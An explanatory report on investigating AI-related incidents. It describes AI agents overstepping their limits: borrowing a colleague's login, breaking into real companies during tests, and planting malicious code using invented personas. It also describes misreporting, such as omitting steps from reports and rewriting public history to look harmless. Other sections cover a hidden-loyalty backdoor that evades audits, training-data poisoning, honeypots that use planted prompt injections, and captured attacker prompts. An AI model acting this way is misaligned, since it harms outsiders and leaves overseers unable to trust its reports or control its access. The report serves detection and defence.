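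A hidden loyalty is more flexible because it doesn't depend on a fixed phrase or produce a fixed response. The model secretly favours a particular person or organisation when the circumstances are right. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger tested whether auditors could detect one. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage extreme acts, including violence, when a user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The models were trained to behave like ordinary assistants the rest of the time.

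The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that involved both the target politician and a user with extreme views. The rate fell to at most 2.5% with the target politician but without the extreme views, and to at most 1% with a different politician. An employee using such a model for everyday work would almost never see anything wrong.

The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. Their five techniques included asking directly about loyalties and starting a reply for the model to complete. The researchers varied what the auditors knew in advance and repeated the tests on models whose poisoned training data they had diluted with ordinary conversations.

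| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate, main models | Highest detection rate, diluted data |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Also, when the loyalty appears | 0% | 0% |
| Also, whom it favours, but not when it appears | 17% | 3% |

Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so the difference between 17% and 3% is uncertain. The 0% rates are more convincing because they held for every technique and model. Petri, an automated auditing agent that conducts longer conversations, did no better when it wasn't given the politician's name.

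When told both the politician and the circumstances, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before any of this training. A suspicious answer is therefore poor evidence of a hidden loyalty unless the auditor compares it with answers from a clean version of the same model, or finds that the behaviour disappears with other politicians.

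Comparing two versions of a model helps only if the auditor uses the right prompts. On ordinary conversations, the main models' word predictions barely differed from those of the originals, so an auditor who does not know what to ask about may see no difference.

The study has limits that could make detection look harder than it is. Its models did not reliably show the loyalty in Petri's conversations, even when Petri was given all the facts, so an auditor sometimes had little to find. The models were also far smaller than today's leading ones. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor with access to a model's internal workings might do better.

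### Looking in the training data

The same study found better evidence in the training data. The researchers had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random examples from each dataset and rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven examples with the top rating were poisoned examples. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% it was one of three.

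Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring training data can be a primary defence, since even one flagged example can start an investigation. The result is promising but rests on very few examples. A random sample of 100 examples from the most heavily poisoned dataset would contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. These examples also openly encouraged political violence, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers can design training data that seems harmless to a monitor.

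Sampling is less likely to catch poisoned data the rarer it is. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A random sample of 100 documents from a collection of millions would almost certainly contain none of them.

That research also means that poisoned data alone does not point to an insider, because developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web, where outsiders can place documents. Investigators need to know how the data got in. If it appeared in an internal dataset after the last review, under an employee's account, an insider becomes much more likely, though a thief could have used the account. An unreviewed change to the training code is similar evidence. Without a dated copy of each dataset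 and a history of edits, investigators may find the poisoned data but be unable to tell who might have added it.

### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that relies on two signs. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can leak parts of them. They also process text differently when the trigger is present, and TechRadar reports that their output becomes less random.

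The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. That is a good result, but 13 clean models is a small sample, because a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise none on 13 clean models about one time in twenty. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner does not examine an agent's memory or harness. According to AI News, it also needs the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model through an online service can't use it.

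Later studies found cases where this approach works badly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 passages without a prompt, hoping for clues about the trigger, but only one passage was related to it.

*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) tested a trigger-reconstruction scanner on 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole type of task and had no separate trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none of them. Their median detection score was 0.14, slightly lower than the 0.17 for clean models, so moving the alarm threshold would not have helped. But the text the scanner extracted from each of the 18 models contained fragments of the biased content, so an analyst who read it might have noticed a problem.

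Defenders can also watch for a backdoor activating, without first finding its trigger. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The researchers had built those backdoored models themselves, and Lamerton and Roger note that nobody yet knows whether the method works on a model trained to deceive such detectors.

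A positive scan still would not identify a culprit. Microsoft notes that "benign failures" in a model's development can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor. Investigators need records of who changed the data, code or weights to connect a backdoor to a person.

### Evidence about the person

Specialists in insider threats have long looked beyond computer records to ask whether someone's role requires the access, and whether the person has a grievance, is about to leave, or shows signs of financial trouble. The US government has formal versions of this practice for people with access to classified information. Pistillo and colleagues list continuous vetting, monitoring of activity on classified networks, common guidelines for judging who may hold access, and early contact with people who seem to be heading towards a damaging act.

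The authors call these measures successful, but give no figures for how many insiders the measures catch or how many innocent people they bring under suspicion. Their examples are mixed. They note that some insiders have hidden their actions for decades, and cite Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed secrets to a foreign state. A programme may well deter some insiders, but this benefit is hard to measure because people who are deterred never appear in any list of cases.

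These signs are hard to use because they are common and deliberate harm is rare. In a hypothetical company of 5,000 employees, five will misuse an agent this year. Three of those five have a serious grievance, and so do 10% of the others. A search for grievances would find about 500 people, more than 99% of them innocent. Any company that rations computing power will have many unhappy researchers, so the grievance that ByteDance described could not have identified a suspect on its own.

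Facts about a person are more useful once the records have narrowed the list of suspects. If three employees could have sent the repository to the outside account and one had just resigned to join a competitor, it makes sense to examine that person's sessions first, though the resignation is not evidence of guilt. An insider may also have no financial motive. By the companies' accounts, neither the ByteDance intern nor the employee behind Grok's February change acted for money, so checking their finances would probably have revealed nothing.

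Some signs are also more intrusive to monitor than others. A company already knows people's roles and leaving dates, and can use them to remove unneeded access without accusing anyone. Checking employees' finances or judging their moods is much more intrusive, and can discourage them from admitting to debts or complaining about a manager, which makes it harder to help them before they do any harm.

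DTEX advises companies to monitor the prompts people give agents alongside what the agents do, because prompts help to establish intent, as the developer's request at 17:51 does. But prompts are also a new source of personal information. Employees ask agents about illnesses, pay disputes and other jobs, and a company that searches all their prompts for signs of disloyalty will read a lot that has nothing to do with its agents. It could limit this intrusion by keeping the prompts sealed and opening one person's sessions only when another record shows something suspicious, such as an unexplained transfer.

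## What does it look like when an AI misbehaves without instruction?

In most known cases, an agent that misbehaves without instruction is still trying to do its job. When it meets an obstacle, it looks for another way to finish the task, uses access that nobody offered it, and may leave its use of that access out of its report. In the invented trace below, a manager has asked an agent for the month's sales figures.

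| Time | Entry in the harness trace | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | Queries the sales database; the database refuses access | The task cannot go ahead as planned |
| 10:04 | Retries 11 times, then searches shared folders for logins | The search leaves the files the task needs |
| 10:21 | Logs in with a colleague's password from an old script and reads the figures | Nobody issued that login to the agent |
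| 10:26 | Reports: "Figures compiled from the sales database" | The report omits the borrowed login |

The agent used a colleague's access to fetch the figures the manager had asked for. The figures are correct, and the sentence at 10:26 is literally true. The hijacked accounts agent also gave its user a correct answer, but it used its access to send bank details to a stranger.

### From an obstacle to a misleading report

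Agents run into refusals all the time, so the entry at 10:03 isn't cause for alarm, but it can help an operator decide which sessions to watch. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task. Unsolved tasks seem to have had a similar effect on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But AISI's agents behaved the same way in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so an agent can misbehave without meeting an obstacle.

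When an AI agent is blocked, it often puts far more effort into finding another route than the task deserves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a Claude model that could not reach its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others. Another Claude model tried to create an account on a public website. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number before it found an email provider that didn't require one.

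The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered such over-thoroughness, and sophisticated methods applied to a trivial goal, among the most useful signs. They had much less faith in unusual timing. But developers train agents to persist, so where the effort leads is more informative than the effort itself. For example, twelve failed queries to the sales database are normal, but searching shared folders for logins is suspicious.

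The borrowed login at 10:21 is the clearest sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show who is responsible, because a hijacked agent might also borrow a login.

Misleading reports are harder to spot, but AISI has some evidence of how often they occur. In July it published a study of cheating in its hacking tests, where cheating means taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal. The Decoder gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that when AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit cheating and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that the models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought either.

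These rates are a poor guide to how often an office agent would cheat, because in a hacking test the forbidden actions closely resemble the permitted ones. AISI also cautions that the label doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive. An omission is weak evidence, since a summary leaves out nearly everything. It is stronger evidence if the manager would have refused the missing step, and stronger still if the agent denies taking that step when asked directly.

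### Signs that point to the model

An unauthorised action that serves the assigned task and benefits nobody else is one reason to suspect the model. A thief who had hijacked the sales agent would gain little from a finished report delivered to the manager. But the manager might gain if they had no right to see the figures and hoped the agent would find a way in. Investigators therefore need to read the request closely and check what the requester was allowed to see.

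The absence of any outside instruction also points to the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists misalignment that emerges in a model among threats that may have no discrete payload, such as a malicious file or message, to find. This makes misbehaviour harder to prove than prompt injection, where one sentence in an email can be enough. If nothing the sales agent read mentions logins, that is good evidence that the model acted on its own, provided the harness kept the full text.

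Misbehavior that recurs across separate runs is often the most persuasive sign that an AI acted without instruction. Suppose thirty teams use the same model, and in six of them an agent was denied access and then used someone else's login. An outside attacker or a dishonest employee would have had to influence the agents in all six teams. This reasoning works only if the six agents are independent, because agents that share a poisoned memory or a bad setting will also behave alike.

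A mismatch between an agent's report and its trace does little to distinguish misbehaviour from hijacking, because the hijacked accounts agent also left the theft out of its answer. It is more useful for distinguishing misbehaviour from malfunction, since an agent working from a wrong setting would probably describe what it did openly.

### Three breached organisations

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six runs, about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems.

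Each task required the model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments.

| Model | Runs | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
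|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name; reached several hundred rows of customer or other live data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was in a simulation |
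| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's web application after a wide scan | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months. Anthropic found all three cases within a day of starting its review. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

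Anthropic later ran a wider scan. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. By then Anthropic knew of four incidents, and the scan found no others as serious. All four came from environments built by the same partner, which strongly suggests that the set-up mattered. The scan is less reassuring about milder misconduct, and it relied on Claude to judge other Claude models.

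Anthropic considers the original three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what their developers intended. That is a reasonable account of how the attacks started, because the models had been told to attack something and that nothing around them was real, and the prompt didn't limit where they could look.

It explains less well how the attacks continued. Anthropic says that the models which recognised a real system kept going because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then took the 2026 date on the machines as proof that the environment was staged, and never returned to the question. Anthropic concedes that how far Mythos 5 went was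 less than ideal, whatever the model believed.

Only the newest model stopped. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign but acknowledges that three incidents in three different environments are not a controlled comparison. The company also has an interest in the result. It was discussing an independent review with METR.

### AISI's 122 runs

Two days before Anthropic published its findings, AISI discovered an incident of its own. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had given its agents internet access to download tools, which would not normally require Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July.

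AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them, with the developers' safeguards against hacking turned off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It had found a repository that it "appeared to mistakenly believe" was connected to the task, according to AISI material that Willison reproduces. It presented the code as a fix for a crash, invented several people to press the project's maintainers to accept it, and hid instructions for other AI coding tools in a bug report. A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.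 AISI has found no resulting harm.

This case shows nearly all the signs that point to the model. AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that investigators might treat a project's history as a neutral record when the agent under investigation has been rewriting it. AISI could check the public page against its own transcripts, which the project's maintainers did not have.

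It is harder to judge how often this behavior recurs, or how much the models differ, because the runs with unsanctioned actions can't be counted as independent decisions. At least one such action occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), but most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

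The rules were also partly unclear. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deceiving real people. An agent might reasonably be unsure whether it could download a particular tool, but invented identities and malicious code are much harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules, unless the agent believed that the people were part of the test. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

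### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attempt a similar attack, this time in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Here, a supply-chain attack means planting malicious code in software that the target depends on.

| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
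|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI first gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model started from the point where they had failed. The 29.2% is therefore the rate for an agent that already has reason to think the ordinary route won't work and whose safeguards against hacking are turned off. It is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in everyday use.

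Astra made harmless contributions to the simulated project to build trust, and used fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target. Unclear rules may have contributed to the July incident, but they cannot explain the attacks that followed the rewrite.

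Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Such a request gives an investigator valuable evidence that the agent had identified the action as needing approval, but the reply makes it harder to call the action uninstructed. An operator could avoid this ambiguity by having the automatic reply refuse anything outside the written scope.

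OpenAI's own tests gave very different results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and reports fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing work.

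Both sets of results could be accurate, because Astra may leave its scope less often in general but more often after repeated failure. AISI's headline figure also includes completed attacks, which depend on skill as well as willingness, and Astra is better at hacking. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also saw a higher rate of other unsanctioned activities. A company deciding how closely to watch its agents should give more weight to AISI's result if those agents often face tasks they can't complete.

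### Misbehaviour or malfunction?

The accounting agent that ran up the $50,000 cloud bill also disrupted ongoing business transactions, Help Net Security reports. It made more than four calls a second, enough to trigger almost any alarm based on volume. But it was stuck in a loop, and there is no sign that it sought new access or hid anything. A malfunctioning agent tends to repeat itself, whereas the agents in the Anthropic and AISI cases tried something new after each failure.

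The AWS outage of December 2025 is a less clear case of misbehaviour. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that was given a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live environment. The deletion served the task but was far more drastic than it required, which suggests misbehaviour. But they also say that the system was "working as designed", and they mention no borrowed access or misleading report. Investigators would need to know whether the agent got round a check on deletions, whether anyone approved the plan, and whether it considered the effect on customers in its reasoning. If an administrator had given it permission to delete a live environment, that bad setting would have contributed at least as much to the outage as the agent's behaviour.

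A useful test is to ask whether the behaviour would have occurred without the fault in the set-up.

| Case | Fault in the set-up | What the fault does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | Runaway loop | Nothing obvious |
| AWS coding agent | Possibly excessive permissions | Why a routine fix led to a deletion |
| Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's tests | Open internet connection that the prompt denied | Why it continued after recognising a real company |
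| Agents in AISI's tests | Faulty prompts in some runs | Why agents did the same when the prompt was sound |

AISI's case is the strongest evidence of misbehaviour because some of its runs didn't have the faulty prompt. Most companies won't have such a comparison to hand, so their first diagnosis should often be that both the setting and the model are at fault. An operator can then correct the setting at once and keep watching the model.

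### Is a misaligned AI just another insider?

Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk from a misaligned AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a human insider. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They reduce insider risk to two conditions: an insider has authorised access to something valuable, and takes actions that can damage their organisation. An AI agent can meet both conditions, but most US government programmes define an insider as a person, so the agent may go unwatched.

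The evidence for access is strong. AI models now run on the US military's classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users.

The memo's evidence of harmful actions comes mainly from experiments from 2024 and 2025. In Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment, models in staged situations resorted to blackmail. In other experiments, models covertly tried to use a restricted tool, lied about what they had done or tried to disable their oversight. Pistillo and colleagues give no rates for these behaviours and accept that a model may act differently in deployment. Since then, in the Anthropic and AISI incidents, models have harmed or tried to harm real outsiders, though still during tests and without the usual safeguards.

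A single log entry can look the same whether a person or an agent chose the action, and the loss to the company is the same too. Operators may also come to trust an agent much as a manager comes to trust a reliable employee. Bollinger and colleagues found that operators review an agent's work less critically once the agent has proved useful.

The memo goes too far in concluding that AI models have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel. An investigator can learn different things about each. An AI has no debts, foreign travel, resignation letter or grievance against a manager, which are many of the signs an insider-threat team normally watches for. A company that simply added its agents to a programme built around those signs would gain very little.

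In other respects an AI is easier to investigate than an employee. The harness can record everything the AI read and did, and investigators can copy a run and repeat it. A tendency in the model should also appear in other sessions, so after one incident investigators can look for it in thousands of others. This also makes the potential harm larger than with one disloyal employee, because a misaligned model may be working in every department at once.

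The memo's recommendations depend on these differences. It proposes testing models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that still work if both testing and monitoring fail. An employer can put a model through a thousand staged temptations in an afternoon before giving it access to a database, which would be impossible with an employee.

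### Models that suspect a test

Staged temptations are informative only if the model behaves the same way in real situations. According to Help Net Security, AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of the simulation. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such an attack outside a simulation, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents.

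A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, so it looks safer in the test than it is. It may also behave worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. This happened in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package after deciding that the internet it was using was fake. When real security scanners began to install the package, the model assumed they were a scripted part of the test.

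Agents can also be good at working out where they are. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and taken some steps to conceal the surroundings. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Even if nobody tells a model it is being tested, evaluators therefore can't assume it doesn't know. OpenAI's 0% figure for Astra needs the same caution as AISI's 29.2%.

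When a company uses agents for ordinary work, a reference to a simulation in their reasoning text is worth checking. If the sales agent had written "this is probably an exercise" before using its colleague's password, it would have been treating a live database as a practice one. A simple search for such phrases would raise many false alarms in a software team, whose agents write about tests all day, and would miss a model that suspects a simulation without writing it down.

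Records of real use avoid much of this difficulty. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collects AI conversations that users have shared publicly. Bollinger and colleagues say it has documented hundreds of incidents of deception and other worrying behaviour. People are more likely to share startling conversations than dull ones, so the collection can show what models do outside tests but not how often they do it.

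## Can a victim tell whether a person or an AI is behind an intrusion?

The victim of an intrusion usually sees only what reaches its own systems, such as requests, logins and commands. These may show that an AI is carrying out the intrusion. The victim can rarely tell whether a person told the AI to do it, because the instructions are on someone else's computer. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face correctly identified an autonomous agent but could not see that the agent had come from a test at OpenAI.

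Whether an AI agent carried out an attack is easily confused with whether a person launched it. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed a ransomware attack that it calls JADEPUFFER and attributes to an AI agent. *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* (Callahan, 2026) describes the attack as one "without human direction". Fidelis Security, a vendor, makes the narrower claim that no human operator issued commands between the first access and the extortion. On that account, a person could still have launched the agent and waited for the ransom.

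Fidelis also reports that the agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. A person would struggle to diagnose the problem and type a solution that quickly, and an ordinary script can't adapt to an error its author did not foresee. The quick fix is therefore fairly good evidence that an AI was at work, but it doesn't indicate who launched the agent.

The intruder may also be one of the company's own agents. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ says an outside attacker's agent may behave much like an internal one pushing against its guardrails. He advises looking at what happened before and after the attempted access. An outsider normally has to gain a foothold and extra permissions first, whereas the company's own agent should have a known identity and a task.

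### Timing, decisions and output

Bollinger and colleagues propose three kinds of sign for telling an autonomous AI from one that a person is directing. Only three of their 14 interviewees assessed these signs: a cybersecurity practitioner, a researcher who models threats and an AI safety researcher.

The first sign is timing. An autonomous agent can work continuously at great speed, while a person using an AI tends to give an order, wait for the result and give another. All three experts doubted that defenders could rely on timing. Attackers have long added random delays to their automated tools, and an AI could limit its activity to office hours. The safety researcher pointed out that an agent might not even need to disguise its timing, since with plenty of time it could divide a large job into steps and work at an ordinary pace.

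The experts were less dismissive of an intruder's decisions as evidence. They saw almost no difference between how a human and an AI would handle a single step, such as a blocked connection, but thought that differences might appear over a whole attack. Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or share infrastructure, while an AI might do everything itself. A victim will find this difference hard to use, because it seldom knows where an intruder got a password. An AI might also make a choice that no sensible criminal would. One expert recalled an AI trying to submit fabricated research to an open-source repository.

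All three experts considered the amount of output the most reliable way to tell a person from an AI. People have limited time and energy, so they tend to do the minimum. The practitioner gave the example of an attacker disguising malicious code. A person might disguise one function and rename a few variables, but an AI might disguise the entire codebase. A related sign of AI is a highly skilled attack on a trivial target.

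This reasoning is persuasive for recognising an AI, though a well-funded human team can be thorough too. It is less persuasive for showing that nobody directed the AI, because an agent doesn't get tired whether or not someone is directing it. A victim also needs to know an attack's goal to judge whether the attack is out of proportion. The July agents broke into a company for a test score, which is wildly disproportionate. But Hugging Face didn't know about the test, so an intruder collecting credentials and private code would have looked like a capable thief with a sensible target.

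Another interviewee, a software engineer who has built AI products, called the search for AI-specific traces "futile" because agents and people increasingly use the same channels. The engineer would monitor agents in exactly the same way as human attackers. A security engineer added that years of work on automatically flagging unusual server or browser behaviour had never really succeeded, and that hand-written signatures of known threats had worked better.

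The software engineer is probably right about stopping an attack in progress. Whether a person or an AI was behind it matters more afterwards, when the victim has to decide whether to look for a criminal or an AI developer. But security teams do not normally record whether an attack involved AI, so the evidence needed to test the proposed signs is not accumulating.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that the three signs rest on expert judgement and theory, not empirical testing. The Hugging Face intrusion has since provided a real case, but one case cannot show how accurate the signs are.

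### Decoys that test the intruder

Instead of waiting for an intruder to reveal itself, defenders can set up a honeypot, a decoy system that they leave open to attack so they can study whoever arrives. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, built one to find AI hackers. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe how it sorts its visitors:

1. The decoy is a server that accepts remote logins. Its welcome message, files and responses to commands contain planted instructions, which are prompt injections used for defence. An ordinary script can't follow them, but an AI or a person can.
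2. If the visitor complies, further planted text asks it to reveal its own instructions.
3. The researchers then check the visitor's response times. They treat a typical time of about 1.7 seconds or less as a sign of AI, since a person needs longer to read and type.

The method needs both the planted instructions and the timing. Most ordinary bots also responded within 1.7 seconds, so a fast response rules out a person but not a script. In one session, the visitor followed a planted instruction but often waited more than ten seconds between commands, which the researchers took as a strong hint that the visitor was human.

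The decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents in about three months. The project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 possible agents and three confirmed ones through December 2025, the latest count available, or about one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million interactions.

The true share was probably higher, because the method confirms only agents that both follow a planted instruction and respond quickly. Reworr and Volkov set the time limit using agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer model that reasons at length before acting could be too slow to be counted. Their decoys also covered only one kind of service, and attackers with a specific target in mind would have had no reason to visit them.

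Newer attack tools may also ignore planted instructions. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* reports a November 2026 study in which the security company NebuSec tested decoys against ARTEX, an AI tool that plans and carries out attacks. Direct prompt injection failed in all eight attempts. Eight attempts are too few to show that it never works, since a method that succeeds 30% of the time would still fail eight times in a row about one time in seventeen. But Palisade's preferred injection worked every time in Palisade's early tests, so the older counts may not apply to newer tools.

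NebuSec had much more success with booby-trapped files that the tool opened in the normal course of an attack. In 33 of 36 trials, the files let NebuSec run its own code on the attacking side. On 30 November, its public decoys also caught real visitors in two sessions from ARTEX and three from a tool it could not name. This method can identify the software behind an attack, but a company that runs code on an intruder's machine may be breaking the law itself.

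In the same trials, ARTEX strayed outside its assigned target in six of the 36 runs, sometimes contacting real outside domains or cloud services. A victim might therefore also misread an attack because a person had launched the agent against someone else.

### Captured instructions

The best honeypot evidence of human direction comes from decoys that pose as AI models. Attackers look for unprotected models on the internet to run their agents on at the owner's expense. An agent has to send its instructions to the model it uses, so if that model is a decoy, the decoy receives them.

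In the summer of 2026, one of Symantec's decoys captured an attacking agent's entire prompt this way. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the prompt contained instructions to find targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It supplied about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It also included text meant to stop the model from refusing.

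The prompt is unusually clear on both questions. The goals would make money for whoever ran the agent, and the operators had decided in advance that the agent should not wait for permission. A person directed the attack as a whole but would not have directed its individual steps. A targeted company would have seen scans and break-in attempts, perhaps at machine speed, and could easily have concluded that no human was involved.

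The capture shows what the agent was built to do, but not what it achieved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the decoy did not run any of the attackers' tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the criminals stole data, but that Symantec did not give the number of victims. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, citing The Register, says the researchers had no evidence that anyone had used the tool in large-scale attacks. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, but most were general probing and provide little evidence about this agent.

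Zenity Labs, a security research group, reports an earlier capture from 20 March 2026, when someone sent a model server a 140,000-character prompt for Strix, a well-known AI agent for security testing. The prompt targeted a real third-party website and forbade the agent to put "Strix" or any other identifiable marker in its web requests. Some experts in the Bollinger study hoped to recognise agents by small habits, such as misplaced emojis in system health checks. The Strix prompt shows that operators can tell an agent to leave out the most obvious markers.

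The prompt also included a claim that the agent had full authorisation to test its targets. Investigators can't verify such a claim from a captured prompt, but a legitimate tester would have little reason to run the work on a stranger's server.

### What only the model provider can see

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the model's provider can observe the attacker as these decoys do, but during a real attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

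The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, by Anthropic's estimate, including finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by its value to intelligence agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations: starting the break-in, using stolen credentials and deciding what data to take.

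Much of this was invisible to any single target. The table compares what Anthropic reports seeing with what a target could plausibly have seen in its own logs.

| Evidence | Anthropic | One target |
|---|---|---|
| The claim to be testing defences | Visible in the prompts | Not visible |
| Pace of work | Thousands of requests at peak, several operations a second | Only the part aimed at that target |
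| Human approval | Visible as a review and a decision | At most a pause of a few minutes |
| Tools | Visible, with Claude's reasons for using them | Mostly the common tools that any intruder might use |
| Other targets | Visible | Not visible |

Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90% on the pace of the work, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but does not explain how it turned these into a percentage. In one of its two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for at most 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for at most 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was therefore at most about 14%, which is broadly consistent with the estimate. But share of effort is a poor measure of responsibility, because the attacks would not have gone ahead without the person's decisions.

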